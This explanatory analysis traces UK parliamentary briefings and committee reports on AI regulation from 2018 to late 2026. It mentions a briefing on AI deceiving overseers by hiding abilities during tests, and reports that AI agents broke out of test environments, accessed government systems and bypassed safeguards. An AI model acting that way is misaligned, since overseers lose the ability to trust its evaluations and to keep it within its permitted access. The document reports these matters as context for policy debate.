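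But a reference helps only readers who already suspect that the older paper matters. The 2023 briefing instead summarises a report on the creative industries by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published in January 2023 and so recent enough to fall within the researchers' limit. The Intellectual Property Office wanted a copyright exception that would let anyone mine text and data for any purpose, including to train AI. The committee called the plan "misguided" and asked the office to pause it, and the government replied that it would not go ahead. Members can read all of this in a few paragraphs of the briefing, but on the AI Committee it gives them only the title of another briefing.

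The 2023 briefing also reports that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. In 2018 the AI Committee had asked for a global summit on a common ethical framework, and ministers had not responded to the request. Although the two summits had different subjects, a member who knew about the earlier request could have asked why the government had taken five years to agree to one.

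Similarly, a 2026 Library briefing explained how an AI system might deceive the people overseeing it, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test. The briefing did not mention the AI Committee's fifth principle, which had ruled out giving AI the autonomous power to deceive people. A line about the principle would have let members ask what had happened to it.

Briefings on AI also go out of date quickly. In a January 2026 paper, the researchers wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. By November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards.

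The January 2026 briefing also refers members to two papers from the House of Commons Library. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a newer paper from that library, appeared in October and introduces the possible harms of AI and the ways of governing them. The House of Lords Library published a paper the same month on a much narrower subject, the effects of AI on university teaching and graduate jobs.

### The white paper and the end of the AI Council

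The government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gets the most space in the UK part of the July 2023 briefing. It set out five principles for the use of AI in every sector:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
- Organisations should be suitably open about their systems and able to explain them.
- AI should treat people fairly.
- Someone should oversee each system and answer for what it does.
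- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy.

The principles in the government's white paper are easy to confuse with the AI Committee's five principles of 2018, because both lists include fairness and some duty to make AI understandable. The government's list has no counterpart to the committee's right to an education or to its rule about autonomous power. The committee wrote its principles for a code that organisations would sign, while the government wanted existing regulators to apply the white paper's principles in their own sectors.

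Ministers chose not to put the principles into law at first, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. They expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without this duty. In January 2026 the Library still described the principles as non-statutory.

The white paper also ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers had first proposed a small coordination layer, but many of the people they consulted wanted more central coordination. The government therefore took on several support functions itself, such as monitoring risks across the economy and looking for gaps between regulators. The AI Committee had asked for better coordination five years earlier, in 2018, and the Liaison Committee had asked again in 2020, but the briefing presents the complaint as feedback from the latest consultation.

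The same briefing describes the AI Council in the present tense in one section and reports its end in another. On 13 June 2023 Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague recommended dissolving it. Six days later *The Times* reported that the government was already doing so. The researchers wrote that a new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, would replace the council. The department's statement of 7 July differed slightly, saying that the members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would take over the advice and complement the taskforce.

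The taskforce, led by the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, had £100 million to develop a British model. The council had been an advisory body, and the department credited it with a key role in policies such as the National AI Strategy.

### The definition of autonomous weapons

A Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, five years after Lord Browne asked for an inquiry into autonomous weapons. The government responded in February 2024.

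In 2021 ministers still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The January 2026 briefing gives the titles and dates of the inquiry's report and the response under "Read more", but does not summarise what either contains about a definition. It does mention weapons as one of the systems that would make a loss of control most dangerous.

The briefing does report an argument about defining loss of control over AI, similar to the one the AI Committee had made about weapons. The government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss of control. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a "clear, shared definition" of such an event and on criteria for detecting one.

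### From existing regulators to a single regulator

In 2018 the AI Committee preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. According to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, under Lord Evans, also told the government that the UK didn't need a specific AI regulator and that all regulators should adapt.

The 2023 briefing ends with Blair and Hague's call for the UK to set up a regulator "in the medium term", alongside a national laboratory for testing AI.

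Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised narrower, binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The January 2026 briefing describes what happened to that promise. The government repeated it in the King's Speech of July 2024. In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult on them. *The Guardian* reported that June that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. By December Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". Eighteen months after the election, the government had not published a bill.

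In June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked the government in Grand Committee about the case for a bill covering all sectors, and said that he believed there was one (Hansard, 2026). Lord Harper, another Conservative, partly disagreed. He supported principles that existing regulators would apply and weigh against their duties on growth and innovation, but opposed a single AI regulator. He pointed out that this had been the policy of the government in which he served (Hansard, 2026).

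The strongest call for a regulator came on 14 September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) named the Lords AI Committee first among the committees that had done important work in related fields. However, it called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, a very different conclusion from the one the Lords AI Committee had reached in 2018.

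The main argument was about who bears responsibility for AI. UK law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so it falls on the employer, prison or police force using the system and much less on the company that built it. The users often have less power and fewer resources than the developers, and are badly placed to find faults. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. The AI Committee's answer, a regulator for each sector, does little about this problem because the same model may be in use in every sector at once.

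The Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), describes a new law that would ban some uses of AI outright, after a public consultation, and require prior approval for others with a high risk of harm. Low-risk systems would face few requirements. An independent body would take complaints, set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules.

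The two committees disagree less than it appears, because the AI Committee was judging the narrow systems of 2018 and had not ruled out a regulator for later. Its concern about regulators' resources has held up better than its confidence in the regulators themselves. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes a February 2026 hearing of the human rights committee, where regulators warned that new legal powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation. At least 13 UK regulators had responsibilities for AI at the time. A single regulator could help with cooperation, but Parliament would still have to fund and staff it.

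In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the safety of the most advanced models and identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal right of access to models and no power to halt their deployment, and no rule requires companies to report incidents. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs praised its work but stressed that it is not a regulator, and that a company can withhold a model from the institute or carry on when the institute's assessment differs from its own. They proposed several measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

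### The government's position in late 2026

Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July 2026, has an AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could outdo people at every mental task. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said this was not the right approach. The bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, also chairs the human rights committee, whose proposal for a regulator is separate from the ban.

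Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to MPs on 23 September that the government had "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. The campaign group Open Rights Group posted its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December, complaining that ministers had missed the deadline.

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence on AI to the Liaison Committee and also wrote to it on the subject, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). The government's web page does not state which House's committee this is, but it is almost certainly the Commons one. That committee regularly questions prime ministers, and had questioned Burnham's predecessor, Sir Keir Starmer, the previous December (Beyond the Vote, 2025). Burnham's questioners also included an MP, Liam Byrne, who chairs the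 business committee and published part of the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter is therefore almost certainly not a late reply to the Lords committee that wrote the 2020 report.

Burnham told the MPs that companies were using AI to build their next models. He quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He proposed four principles for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, calls these principles guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. Britain would seek agreement on these principles during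 its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. They echo it on incident reporting and independent checks, but the committee had also asked for legal powers over companies. Burnham instead asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The Prime Minister's Office did not announce an AI bill or a regulator.

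It did announce a Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair. The Lords Liaison Committee had asked for one in December 2020.
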